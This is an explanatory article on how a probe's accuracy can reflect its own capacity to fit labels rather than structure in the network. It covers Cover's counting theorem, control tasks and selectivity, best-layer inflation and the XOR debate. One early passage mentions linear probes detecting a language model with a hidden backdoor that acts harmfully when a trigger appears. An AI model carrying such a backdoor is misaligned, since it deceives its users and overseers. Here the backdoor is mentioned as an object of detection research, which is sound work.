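# Capacity Confounds in Interpretability: When a Probe Measures Its Own Ability to Fit

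## What is a probe, and how can its score reflect the probe rather than the model?

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and how they produce their outputs. Engineers design how a network is trained, but they don't specify what it learns to represent. To find out, researchers often train a probe, which is a smaller supervised model, usually a classifier, that predicts some property of an input from what the network computes about that input. If a probe can tell nouns from verbs using only a language model's internal state, researchers usually conclude that the language model represents the difference.

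A high score doesn't always show that the network represents the property being probed. A probe learns from labelled examples, and if it has large capacity, meaning it can fit a wide range of mappings from input to label, it may learn the task from the labels and rely little on the network. A capacity confound is a high score that comes from the probe's flexibility rather than from structure in the network.

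*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent vocabulary items. Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed the same idea for image networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. Much of the later debate concerned ELMo and BERT, language models from 2018 and 2019 that are now of historical interest, but probing is still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes linear probes on a model with a hidden backdoor, which makes the model behave harmfully only when a trigger appears in its prompt. The probes separated triggered from ordinary prompts almost perfectly, but the survey also warns that high accuracy may reflect the capacity of the classifier.

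### One experiment, step by step

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) ran a typical probing experiment. Their target model (the network under study) was ELMo, which processes text through two stacked recurrent layers. They wanted to know whether ELMo represented parts of speech even though it hadn't been trained to label them. Their labels came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences in which every word has one of 45 tags, such as singular noun, plural noun or base-form verb.

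The first step is to run the sentences through the target model, ELMo, with its weights frozen so that the experiment can't change it. At each layer, or stage of computation, ELMo computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every word in the sentence. Hewitt and Liang took the vector h of activations for each word from the first recurrent layer and paired it with the word's tag. Researchers call such a vector a representation when they treat it as carrying information about the input.

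Next comes the probe. In its simplest form it is a linear classifier:

ŷ = softmax(Ah + b)

The matrix A has one row per tag. Multiplying it by h gives every tag a score, b shifts the scores, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Training on 39,832 sentences adjusts only A and b to raise the probability of the correct tag. The reported accuracy is the share of words the probe tags correctly in sentences it was not trained on. The linear probe reached 97.2 percent, and a more flexible probe, with a hidden layer of 1,000 units between h and the output, reached 97.3 percent.

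It is less clear what the 97.2 percent measures. Belinkov writes the score as PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P), where g is the probe, f is the target model, D_O is the model's training data, and D_P is the probe's labelled data. The experimenter chooses g and D_P, which are not properties of the target model. Researchers have nonetheless taken good scores as evidence of the "quality" of a representation, or of the "readability" or "extractability" of information in it, often without defining these words.

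*Designing and Interpreting Probes* (Hewitt, 2019), a blog post that accompanied the experiment, sets out the narrower hypothesis that a probe can test. The hypothesis is that the representation has features that predict the property, and that a particular family of functions, such as linear ones, can use these features after training in a particular way on a particular dataset. The predictions must also hold up on new examples and be better than those from a baseline representation. A network can meet all of these conditions without having any concept of a noun.

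### Where a high score comes from

Some of the probe's score comes from the sentence itself. A word type is a vocabulary item, and a word token is one occurrence of it in a text. Many types have the same part-of-speech tag on nearly every token. For example, "the" is almost always a determiner. ELMo computes a word's activations partly from the word itself, so they tend to reveal its type, and a probe that recovers the type can guess the tag fairly well from that alone.

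Alain and Bengio put the point in general form with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Suppose that X influences Y, and that Z depends on X only through Y. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another to a reader with unlimited computing power. Each layer of a network works only from the output of earlier layers. So whatever the activations reveal about a word's tag, the raw sentence revealed at least as much.

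A target model therefore cannot add information about its input, but it can rearrange that information into a form that a simple reader can use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion in the savannah with a hexadecimal printout of an image file. The printout contains more information, but a person could recognize the danger in time only from the photograph.

Their measurements on ResNet-50, an image classifier, show such rearrangement. They fitted linear probes at successive layers to predict the category of a picture, after reducing each channel of a layer to a single number. Six consecutive measuring points have 1,024 channels each, so the probes there have the same number of weights. Across these points, the error on validation images fell from 77 to 51 percent. Since the probes were the same size, the improvement came from the layers in between. The error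 fell further over the full run from input to last layer, from 99 to 31 percent, but that drop is harder to attribute to the layers alone, because the probe had 3 numbers per picture to work with at the input and 2,048 at the end.

Even the part of a probe's accuracy that is due to the network doesn't have to come from what the network learned. Alain and Bengio found that in a small network for recognising handwritten digits, layers with random weights cut the probe's error from 8 to 2 percent before the network had been trained.

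The rest of the score comes from what the probe itself learns, and Hewitt's post uses a toy language to show how this can mislead. Linguists sort the language's words into three parts of speech, Q, R and S. A model turns each word into one of two symbols, M or N, so it draws at most a two-way distinction. A probe that sees only these symbols must make mistakes, which show that the model does not separate all three parts of speech. Real activations carry more information. If they also identify the word, the probe can memorise from its labels which words are R and which are S. Its accuracy then rises, and the model appears to draw a three-way distinction that it does not draw.

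Something similar may have happened in the ELMo experiment. Hewitt and Liang trained ten linear probes and ten with a hidden layer, and compared their errors by hand. The probes with a hidden layer often mistook singular proper nouns ending in -s for plurals, as with "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." The linear probes made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probes with a hidden layer detected separate signals for proper nouns and plural endings, and combined them into a new category. This is only a hypothesis, but it illustrates how a probe might construct a category itself instead of reading it from the model.

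In the extreme case, the probe learns the whole task itself. If the activations preserve the whole sentence, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task that someone could learn from the sentence. Hewitt compares this to training a neural network to name the objects in a camera's pictures. Nobody would say that the camera had learned to classify images, because the network learned to do that from the pictures.

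### Why held-out data does not settle the question

Testing a probe on new sentences protects against one kind of false result. A probe with too many weights can memorise its training examples individually, and Alain and Bengio warn that its measurements would then be "entirely meaningless". Held-out data exposes this because memorised answers don't help the probe with new examples.

A probe that has learned a general rule will do well on held-out sentences, wherever the rule came from. Suppose it has learned from its labels that the word "dog" is a noun. It will tag "dog" correctly in new sentences, even though the target model may have done nothing more than pass along the identity of the word. Similarly, a good image classifier labels new photographs correctly, but this doesn't show that the camera can recognise what is in them. Held-out accuracy shows that the mapping from activations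 to tags extends beyond the training sentences, but not how much of that mapping was already present in the activations and how much the probe built from labels.

The standard remedies for overfitting fall short for the same reason. They are designed to close the gap between training and test accuracy, which may already be small here. Hewitt and Liang used control tasks, which give each word type a random but consistent label, and found that dropout did not reliably stop probes from memorising these labels. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the probe during training, was the most popular remedy at the time.

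### Goodhart's law

Economists call a related problem Goodhart's law. Around 1970, Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, helped to show that the demand for money in Britain followed a fairly stable statistical relationship, and the Bank used this result to argue for lifting direct controls on lending. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the relationship for broad money, the Bank's preferred measure, broke down within a couple of years, while the one for narrow money held. Other countries had similar trouble, and the central bank's chosen measure of money almost always failed worst. Goodhart turned this pattern into a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference in Sydney. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference, identifies his paper as the first reference to Goodhart's law.

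*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes that paper's claim that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. The more familiar version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's commentary on audit in British universities.

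Manheim and Garrabrant describe a regulator who cares about a goal G but can observe only a proxy M. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between the two. In probing, G is the structure in the target model, such as how far its activations are organised by part of speech, and M is the probe's accuracy. Training the probe raises M directly but cannot change G, because the target model is frozen.

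The closest match in their taxonomy is metric manipulation, in which the regulator sets the metric and leaves everything else unchanged, as when a teacher changes the grades. The match is loose because fitting a probe, which guesses at random beforehand, is also how the researcher finds whatever structure exists, so part of the rise in accuracy reflects structure that the probe found. A second variant, regressional Goodhart, applies to choosing among several probes. If M equals G plus an error, selecting the highest M also selects a large error. A researcher who keeps the highest-scoring probe therefore selects partly for capacity, and Hewitt and Liang suggest that capacity may explain the extra 0.1 point of their more flexible probe.

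The analogy with Goodhart's law is limited because a frozen network does not react to a probe or try to influence its score, though this would change if a developer trained the network against the probe's output. British banks reacted to the new regime by competing harder for deposits, which in Goodhart's view is a large part of why his relationship broke down. Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial variant also requires an agent with its own goals. There is also no earlier period in which probe accuracy tracked structure reliably and then stopped, because accuracy is a target from the first step of training and nobody has an independent measurement of the structure to compare it with.

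El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it does harm. Probing can only show the weak form, because an overpowered probe misleads the researcher about the network without changing the network itself.

### Thermometer or craftsperson

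Alain and Bengio suggested thinking of probes as thermometers that measure the temperature at many places in the network at once. The analogy is partly right, because they made sure that fitting a probe never altered the network, just as a good thermometer barely disturbs what it measures. Their probes were also linear, and fitting a linear classifier of this kind is a convex problem with no inferior local optima, so the reading depends little on luck in training. But manufacturers calibrate a thermometer before anyone uses it, whereas a probe is calibrated on the same activations it is supposed to measure, with the right answers supplied.

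Hewitt and Liang compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on both their materials and their own expressivity. A high score may therefore reflect a good representation or a capable probe. Barez and colleagues note that low accuracy is ambiguous too, since it can mean that the information is missing or that the probe is too weak to extract it. They add that success with a complex probe may show only that a property is "computable from" a representation, not that it is "encoded in" it.

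Some researchers disagree that probes should therefore be simple. According to Belinkov, Pimentel and colleagues argue for using the most complex probe because it gives the best estimate of the information the target model has about a property. That is sound advice for measuring how much information the activations hold, but it does not help explain what the target model did to the sentence. By the data processing inequality, an ideal probe would do at least as well on the sentence alone.

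## How much can a probe fit with no help from the model?

Even a probe with limited flexibility can fit labels that have nothing to do with the network. A theorem from 1965 gives the exact number of labellings a linear probe can fit, and that number is very large in a space with thousands of dimensions.

### Counting the labellings

Consider a linear probe that sorts examples into two classes. Each example is a list of d activations, which makes it a point in d-dimensional space, and the probe cuts this space in two with a flat boundary, or hyperplane. N points have 2^N possible labellings, since each point can go into either class. The information theorist Thomas Cover showed that hyperplanes through the origin can produce

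C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)]

of them, where (n choose k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of n. The points must be in general position. As Orhan (2014) explains in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, this means that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. Apart from that, it makes no difference where they lie.

The proof adds one point at a time. If a hyperplane produces a labelling of N points, a new point falls on one side of it or the other, so the labelling extends to N+1 points in at least one way. It extends in both ways if some hyperplane that produces the old labelling also passes through the new point, because a slight tilt can then put the point on either side. Hyperplanes that must pass through a given point have one fewer degree of freedom, so C(N, d−1) labellings extend in both ways. This gives C(N+1, d) = C(N,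 d) + C(N, d−1), and the formula follows by induction.

With four points in a plane, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 labellings. We can confirm this by drawing a line through the origin, marking one side as positive, and rotating the line by a full turn. It crosses each point twice, and the labelling changes at each of the eight crossings.

Now let d be 4,096, a common number of activations per layer in medium-sized language models. As long as N is no larger than d, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and C(N, d) equals 2^N, so a linear probe can fit any labelling of up to 4,096 examples. At N = 2d the sum includes exactly half of the coefficients, so the probe can still fit half of all labellings of 8,192 examples. The drop around that point is steep: the share is about 98 percent at 8,000 examples and about 1 percent at 8,400. (A probe with a bias term has one extra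 dimension, which hardly changes these figures.)

Many probing datasets are far below this limit. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) fits a probe with 8,192 inputs to 100 examples, and warns that such a probe will fit its training data perfectly whether or not there is any signal. Perfect training accuracy is therefore not evidence of a signal. Real activations often vary mostly along a few directions, so fitting arbitrary labels may require very large weights. Penalizing large weights makes such fits harder but doesn't rule them out.

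One alternative is to avoid training a probe. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how many dimensions a random subspace needs before the two classes become linearly separable. If few dimensions are enough, the activations are well organised for that labelling. The measure uses no trained weights and no train-test split, so it avoids the inflated results that probes give in high-dimensional spaces.

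### Probes with hidden layers

Probes with a hidden layer can fit much more. The universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko proved in 1989 for one class of networks, shows that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, if it has enough hidden units. The theorem concerns functions over a whole region and sets no limit on the number of units. For a probe, the more relevant question is how large it must be to fit a given set of labels.

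*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang et al., 2016) describes a network that can fit any labelling of n points in d dimensions using 2n + d parameters. For 10,000 examples with 4,096 activations each, that is 24,096 parameters. The network projects the points onto a line along which no two coincide. Each hidden unit is a ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, and its threshold lies just below one of the points. The lowest point therefore activates only the first unit, the next point activates the first two, and so on. Starting from the lowest point, one can set each unit's output weight to give its point the correct label without changing the outputs for the points below.

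This takes one hidden unit per example, but other constructions need fewer. *Randomly Initialized One-Layer Neural Networks Make Data Linearly Separable* (Ghosal, Mahankali and Sun, 2022) cites one in which the number of hidden units grows only as the number of examples divided by d. So a probe with 1,000 hidden units may be able to fit far more than 1,000 arbitrary labels.

For this reason, Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, argue against probes that can approximate any function. They look for probe families that have a limited number of coefficients and give equivalent results under any invertible linear change of coordinates, with or without a shift. They prove that only polynomials up to a fixed degree qualify, with linear probes as degree one. Even a full quadratic probe on 4,096 activations has about 8.4 million coefficients. By Cover's rule of two examples per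 coefficient, which he extended to curved boundaries, it can fit half of all possible two-class labelings of about 16.8 million examples. Lee and Kondor use a restricted form with far fewer coefficients.

### Memorising examples and memorising words

A classifier can fit its training labels perfectly and still predict new ones no better than chance. Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, after replacing every label with a random one. One of their networks, a version of Inception, still reached 100 percent accuracy on the training pictures but scored only 9.78 percent on the test pictures, about what guessing would give. With the true labels and the same settings, it scored 100 percent on the training pictures and 85.75 percent on the test pictures.

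More capacity could not have raised the 9.78 percent test accuracy. Zhang and colleagues drew each label independently, so the training labels contain no information about the test labels.

The control tasks of Hewitt and Liang are random in a different way. Each word type gets one random label, which all its tokens share in both the training and test sentences. A probe can therefore score well on the held-out test by memorising a lookup table from words to labels.

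If each word type has a fixed but meaningless label, a probe that memorizes these labels can fail only on words absent from the training data. If a share s of the test tokens belong to types the probe has seen, and it guesses the rest correctly with probability c, its highest expected accuracy is s + (1 − s)c. With 95 percent of tokens seen and a 10 percent chance of guessing correctly, that is 95.5 percent.

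Cover's theorem helps to explain why even a linear probe can store many such entries. If each word type produced the same activation vector in every sentence, the probe would have only one label to fit per type, however often the word appeared. With 4,096 dimensions, it could then store any two-way labelling of a 4,000-word vocabulary, even for a corpus of millions of tokens. Context does alter real activations, but the linear probe on ELMo still predicted random tags correctly for 71 percent of held-out tokens.

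The same problem can arise with anything that appears in both the training and test data, such as a person's name, a speaker or a sentence template. One remedy is to split the data by the recurring item. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) divides its query words into three groups so that no probe is tested on a word from its training data. This prevents a probe from succeeding by memorizing a label for each word, but it could still learn a rule from its labels, such as one about word endings.

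### How a random layer makes new properties readable

So far we have considered only the probe's own capacity, but the layer a linear probe reads can also add to what the probe can fit. The simplest example is XOR, which is true when exactly one of two bits, a and b, is 1.

No linear function of a and b can separate the XOR cases from the others. For any linear function f with a constant term, f(0,0) + f(1,1) equals f(1,0) + f(0,1). XOR would require both terms on the left to be negative and both on the right to be positive, which is impossible. Adding a single ReLU unit, h = ReLU(a + b − 1), solves the problem, because XOR then equals a + b − 2h:

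| a | b | h | a + b − 2h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The unit h computes "a and b" and was not designed for XOR. Almost any other unit would let a linear probe compute XOR too. One example is a ReLU with random weights on a and b that is active for some of the four combinations and inactive for others. Unless one of its weights is exactly zero, its output has the form α + βa + γb + δab with nonzero δ. A linear probe that can also read a and b can recover the product ab from this output, and therefore XOR, which equals a + b − 2ab. If δ is small, the probe needs large weights, and noise in the activations can make the result unreliable.

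Random layers can also make data much more complicated than two bits linearly separable. *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks* (Dirksen, Genzel and colleagues, 2021) proves that two wide enough ReLU layers with random weights will, with high probability, make any two classes linearly separable, provided the classes are some minimum distance apart. The classes can even be a cloud of points with arbitrary labels. Ghosal and colleagues show that one random layer is enough. Their proof requires, for each point, a unit that is active on that point and inactive on every point of the other class that is no further from the origin. A random unit has a small but positive probability of doing this, so a wide enough layer contains such a unit for every point. The probe can ignore the other units by giving them zero weight.

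The widths these theorems require can be too large to be practical. The width required by Ghosal and colleagues' first bound grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. For 100 points in a ten-dimensional ball of radius 1, with the classes at least 1 apart, this bound requires about 700 billion units for a 99 percent chance of success. Their second bound depends on the complexity of the data instead of the number of dimensions. Dirksen and colleagues expect that the widths they require could be smaller too, and cite other work in which the number of units needed for memorisation grows roughly in proportion to the number of points.

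Still, the mechanism undermines the common argument that linear probes are too simple to solve the task themselves. A random nonlinear layer followed by a linear probe is a nonlinear classifier of the layer's input, even though only the probe is trained. The probe may therefore succeed at a task when neither the probe alone nor the network's training alone could explain its success. This is one reason researchers also test probes on untrained networks.

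### XORs in a trained language model

In 2024, interpretability researcher Sam Marks's forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* started a discussion of whether this happens in trained language models. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind had suggested that when two features are linearly readable in a language model, their XOR often is too, even if the model has no obvious use for it. Marks thought this was absurd and ran experiments to refute it.

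Marks used 3,000 short statements about the locations of cities, half of them negated, such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela." He put "Alice:" in front of some and "Bob:" in front of the rest, then trained linear probes on the activations at layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B, taken at the final full stop. One target was the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains not", a combination with no natural meaning. In every case he tried, he found probes with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on XORs of this kind, and he conceded that Shah was right.

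The training accuracy of these probes would have been uninformative, because Marks trained them on 2,400 statements (80 percent of the data) in a space of 5,120 dimensions, where Cover's theorem says a linear probe can generally fit any labelling. The evidence is the probes' accuracy on the remaining 20 percent. The two features recur in every statement, so a rule for combining them carries over to new statements.

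Marks also tested whether random features could explain the result by shuffling the weights within each of the model's parameter matrices and refitting the probes. The probes could still read "Alice" and "not", but the XOR probe reached at most 75 percent accuracy. A probe can reach that figure without access to XOR by computing "a or b", which matches XOR in three of the four cases. So in this experiment, the XOR signal depended on something the model had learned.

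Some probes on the shuffled model scored well below 50 percent, which Marks traced to the small dataset. If exactly half of the statements about India are true, and the training set happens to contain more true ones than false, the test set must contain more false ones than true. A probe that learns to associate India with truth will then do worse than chance on the test set. The low scores went away in a repeat with 10,000 inputs.

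The replies offered several explanations. Fabien Roger passed artificial data through ten random layers and found that XOR became readable only if the input contained many copies of each feature, as activations in real models often do. Another commenter suggested interference, meaning that a model may compute feature a slightly differently when b is present, and a probe can pick up any systematic difference. The effect also seems to depend on the model and the data. In the small model Pythia-70m, XOR probes exceeded 75 percent only at the last layer and at one point in training. A reader who tried Alice and the sentiment of Amazon reviews on an unnamed model also did not exceed 75 percent, but had low confidence in the result.

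A proof in one reply shows that the number of dimensions needed to make every XOR of n features readable, including XORs of three or more features, grows exponentially with n. By this argument, 5,120 dimensions are too few for 25 features. A model can therefore make only a small selection of the possible XORs readable.

The main worry in probing is that the probe learns the wrong thing. If b is always 0 in the training data, a and "a XOR b" are identical, and a probe for a may rely on both equally. On data where b is 1, the two signals are opposites and cancel out, so the probe performs at chance. Marks noted that real probes usually do better than this. His probe for true statements generalized well from Alice to Bob, but less well from plain statements to negated ones.

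*Compressed Computation* (2025) gives a possible reason, based on a small network trained to compute "a and b" for many pairs of inputs. XOR becomes readable from this network as a by-product, but reading it takes larger weights. In the worked example, the weight vector for XOR is about 2.4 times as long as the one for a. Training that penalises large weights will therefore tend to favour a over XOR.

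### Choosing the best layer

Researchers can also inflate a score without changing the probe. They commonly fit a probe at every layer and report the best result. Suppose no layer contains any signal and the test has 100 items with two equally likely answers. The accuracy at each layer will scatter around 50 percent with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 points. If the model has 32 layers and their results are independent, the best will on average be about two standard errors above the mean, or close to 60 percent. If the researcher also tries ten settings at each layer and all 320 results are independent, the expected best rises to between 64 and 65 percent.

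Real layers are not independent, because each one builds on the last. Probes on neighbouring layers therefore tend to get the same items right by chance, which shrinks the effect. If 32 layers behaved like five independent ones, the expected best accuracy would be about 56 percent. A larger test set also shrinks the effect. With 10,000 items, the expected best accuracy across 32 independent layers would be only about 51 percent.

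Published measurements of this inflation vary widely. *Character Information in Language Models* probes twelve layers per model and found that choosing the best layer on the test data raised average scores by only 0.001 to 0.019. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which examines networks trained on recordings of brain activity, found an average increase of 0.034 and a maximum of 0.191. In 9 of its 36 comparisons, a middle layer seemed to beat the network's output only because the layer was chosen using the test data. In 11 others, a middle layer still beat the output when the layer was chosen without using the test data.

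*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of a Polish language model, estimates how well a probe can score by chance. It uses AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, for which guessing gives 0.5. The study shuffled the labels 1,000 times, each time refitting the probe and choosing the best layer again. Probes fitted to the shuffled labels averaged about 0.65, and a real result had to exceed 0.72 to 0.74, depending on the model, to beat 95 percent of them. Part of the excess over 0.5 comes from the scoring rule, which replaces any AUROC below 0.5 with the value equally far above it, so even a single layer would average more than 0.5 by chance.

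The usual protection is to make every choice on data not used for the final score. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 32 layers by cross-validation within the training set, fitting on part of it and scoring on the rest in rotation, before using the evaluation data. *From Behavior to Mechanism* chooses the penalty on its probe's weights similarly, with a second round of cross-validation inside the first.

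Cross-validated scores vary more by chance than the standard formula for a single test set predicts. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) measured the spread by running its whole procedure on pure noise, and set its threshold using a spread 1.4 times the formula's value. If the true spread is that large, a test that uses the formula's value and aims for a 5 percent false positive rate will have a rate of about 12 percent.

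## Can the probe learn labels that mean nothing?

A probe that has memorised a label for every word can pass a test on new sentences. Hewitt and Liang used this weakness to measure how much a probe can memorise. They trained the same probe again on meaningless labels and compared the two scores. If the probe does almost as well on the meaningless labels, its score on the real ones is weak evidence about the network.

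### How to build a control task

Hewitt and Liang called the meaningless version a control task. It uses the same sentences, activations and set of possible answers as the real task. For part-of-speech tagging, the first step is to draw one of the 45 tags at random for each word type. Suppose "dog" draws the tag for adverbs. Every token of "dog" then counts as an adverb, whatever its role in the sentence, in both the training and the test data. The next step is to train a probe of the same design, with the same settings, on the new labels. The last step is a subtraction:

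selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

This works because the labels have two properties, which Hewitt and Liang call randomness and structure. The labels are random, so the target model cannot have learned them in advance, but each word type keeps its label, which gives the probe something to learn. The probe can succeed only by identifying each word from the activations and memorizing its label.

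Hewitt and Liang drew each of the 45 tags with a probability equal to its share of tokens in the real data, so common tags stayed common. They say that the exact distribution isn't crucial, but matching the real one can matter when a few answers dominate. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, trained probes to read answers from the middle layers of six language models. When the task was to name an object's colour, the probes had the right answer among their ten best guesses more than 82 percent of the time, but probes trained on control labels did as well or better in all six models. Nadaf concluded that the probes were exploiting how often each colour occurs, and rejected all six apparent successes.

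Words that occur only in the test data put a ceiling on the control score, since the probe can only guess their labels.

The control task stops working if the training and test data have no types in common. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with probes on two small language models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. Some of the probes predicted statistics about short token sequences, such as how likely one token is to follow another, and no sequence appeared in both the training and test data. The paper scores these probes by R², which is negative when predictions are worse than always guessing the average. The control probes had negative scores, so subtracting those scores made selectivity higher than the real probe's own score.

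In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict how many times a letter occurs in a word. They skipped the control task because they used different words for training and testing, so memorising words could not help.

### Part-of-speech tags in ELMo

Hewitt and Liang ran control tasks for the experiment on ELMo's first layer and the Penn Treebank. The table shows accuracy in percent. The first three probes use the default settings, and the last three have a ten-dimensional bottleneck.

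| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers, 10 units each | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the linear probe raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the meaningless ones, so the extra capacity was useful almost entirely for memorising.

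Hewitt and Liang then tried several ways of restraining the probes. With dropout at a rate of 0.4, the accuracy of the probe with one hidden layer on the control tags rose from 92.8 to 93.4 percent, and its selectivity fell from 4.5 to 4.1. The probe with two hidden layers also became less selective, but the linear probe's selectivity rose to 29.8.

Shrinking the hidden layer worked much better. With 10 units instead of 1,000, the probe lost 0.1 points on the real tags and 12.2 points on the control tags. This is probably because words with the same real tag have something in common in ELMo's activations, so ten units are enough to sort them, whereas the probe has to memorize random tags word by word, which takes more units. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the commonly used hidden layers of several hundred or a thousand units were far too large.

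Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity, which Hewitt and Liang took as a sign that real tagging requires fewer examples than memorising does. Part of this gain is automatic, because a smaller training set contains fewer word types, so more test words are new and the maximum accuracy on the control task falls. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, helped only at certain strengths, and stopping training early made little difference for part-of-speech tags.

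Researchers still use this check on newer models. Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023), in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, tested a probe with one hidden layer on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. It scored 96 percent on 17 real tags and 63 percent on control tags, a selectivity of 33 points. That equals the best result in the table above, but the two results aren't directly comparable. Starace and colleagues stopped the control training after as many steps as the real task had taken, which may have left the probe too little time to memorise the control tags. The vocabulary and the number of unseen words also differ between datasets. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds a similar control by giving each unique word in MasakhaPOS, a part-of-speech dataset, a random tag. In languages with many forms of each word, more test words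 are likely to be new, which by itself would lower the control score.

### Dependency edges

Hewitt and Liang's second task was harder. The probe had to pick out each word's parent in a dependency tree, choosing from all the words in the sentence. Every word except the root attaches to a parent. A subject, for example, usually attaches to its verb.

The answer is a position in the sentence, and sentences vary in length, so assigning each word type a fixed random position would not work. Hewitt and Liang instead randomly assigned each type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word, or to the last word.

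A bilinear probe replaced the linear one. It scores each pair of words by multiplying their activations through a matrix of weights. It found 89.0 percent of the real parents and 82.4 percent of the arbitrary control parents, for a selectivity of 6.6. The probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3 and 93.0 percent, so it learned the arbitrary attachments slightly better than the real syntax. The probe with two hidden layers scored 93.9 and 92.0 percent.

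Dropout gave mixed results here. It raised the bilinear probe's selectivity to 16.7, compared with 7.9 under the weight-decay setting Hewitt and Liang chose for that probe. (The paper's text gives 16.7 as the result without dropout, but its table lists it under dropout.) Selectivity rose only to 0.7 for the probe with one hidden layer and fell from 1.9 to 1.3 for the probe with two.

The most accurate probes on this task had hidden layers, even after Hewitt and Liang had tuned every probe for selectivity. They inferred that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of ELMo's information about syntax, and accepted that a researcher might choose a less selective probe to get it.

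The control task partly explains the low selectivities on dependency edges. The probe has to remember one of only three behaviours for each word, which is much easier than remembering one of 45 tags. The selectivity of 6.6 on dependency edges therefore can't be compared directly with the 26.0 on parts of speech.

Even negative selectivity doesn't show that the target model lacks a property. Wang and colleagues probed for the distance between a word and its parent, and for the word's depth, which is the number of steps from it to the root of the tree. In both Pythia models, selectivity was negative for both properties throughout training. Their explanation is that a linear probe can easily identify the word, which is all the control task requires, while distance and depth depend more on the rest of the sentence. But selectivity rose steadily on both tasks during training, so these properties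 were becoming easier to read from the models.

### Which layer knows more?

Researchers also use probes to compare layers. Several studies from 2018 and 2019 found that probes tagged parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, which suggested that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with a linear probe and also measured selectivity. For comparison, they ran ELMo's trained word embeddings through an untrained contextualizer, a network with random weights that mixes information between neighbouring words. The control scores in the table are calculated from the other two columns.

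| Activations | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained contextualizer | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The second layer's accuracy is barely higher than a random network's, and with a hidden layer in the probe it is slightly lower, at 97.0 percent against 97.1. But the control scores fall from row to row, which means that word identity is hardest to read from the second layer. Hewitt and Liang argued that a probe on this layer has less chance to look up words and must rely more on something ELMo learned about parts of speech. The first layer's 0.6-point lead over the second may come only from easier access to the words.

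This is a plausible reading, but selectivity can't confirm it. The second layer's selectivity is 5.4 points higher because accuracy is 6.0 points lower on the control task and only 0.6 points lower on the real one. A layer can thus gain selectivity just by making words harder to identify, without carrying any more information about their tags. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* concludes that the result "merely reopens the question". The pattern is also less clear on dependency edges, where the bilinear probe was slightly more selective on the first layer (6.7 against 6.2) but the probe with one hidden layer was more selective on the second (1.4 against −1.0).

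### Is memorising a fault?

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda et al., 2020) agrees that probes need baselines but objects to the design of control tasks. It notes that the ideal solver for a control task is a lookup table with no trained weights. The table returns a word's training label if the word occurred in training, and the most common label otherwise. This gives the highest accuracy possible when some test words didn't occur in training.

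Hewitt and Liang designed the control task so that only memorising would help. Each word always has the same label, so a lookup table solves the task perfectly, apart from new words. Real tagging is different because an ambiguous word like "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on context. This limits the comparison, since the control task does not measure how well a probe could learn to handle such words by itself.

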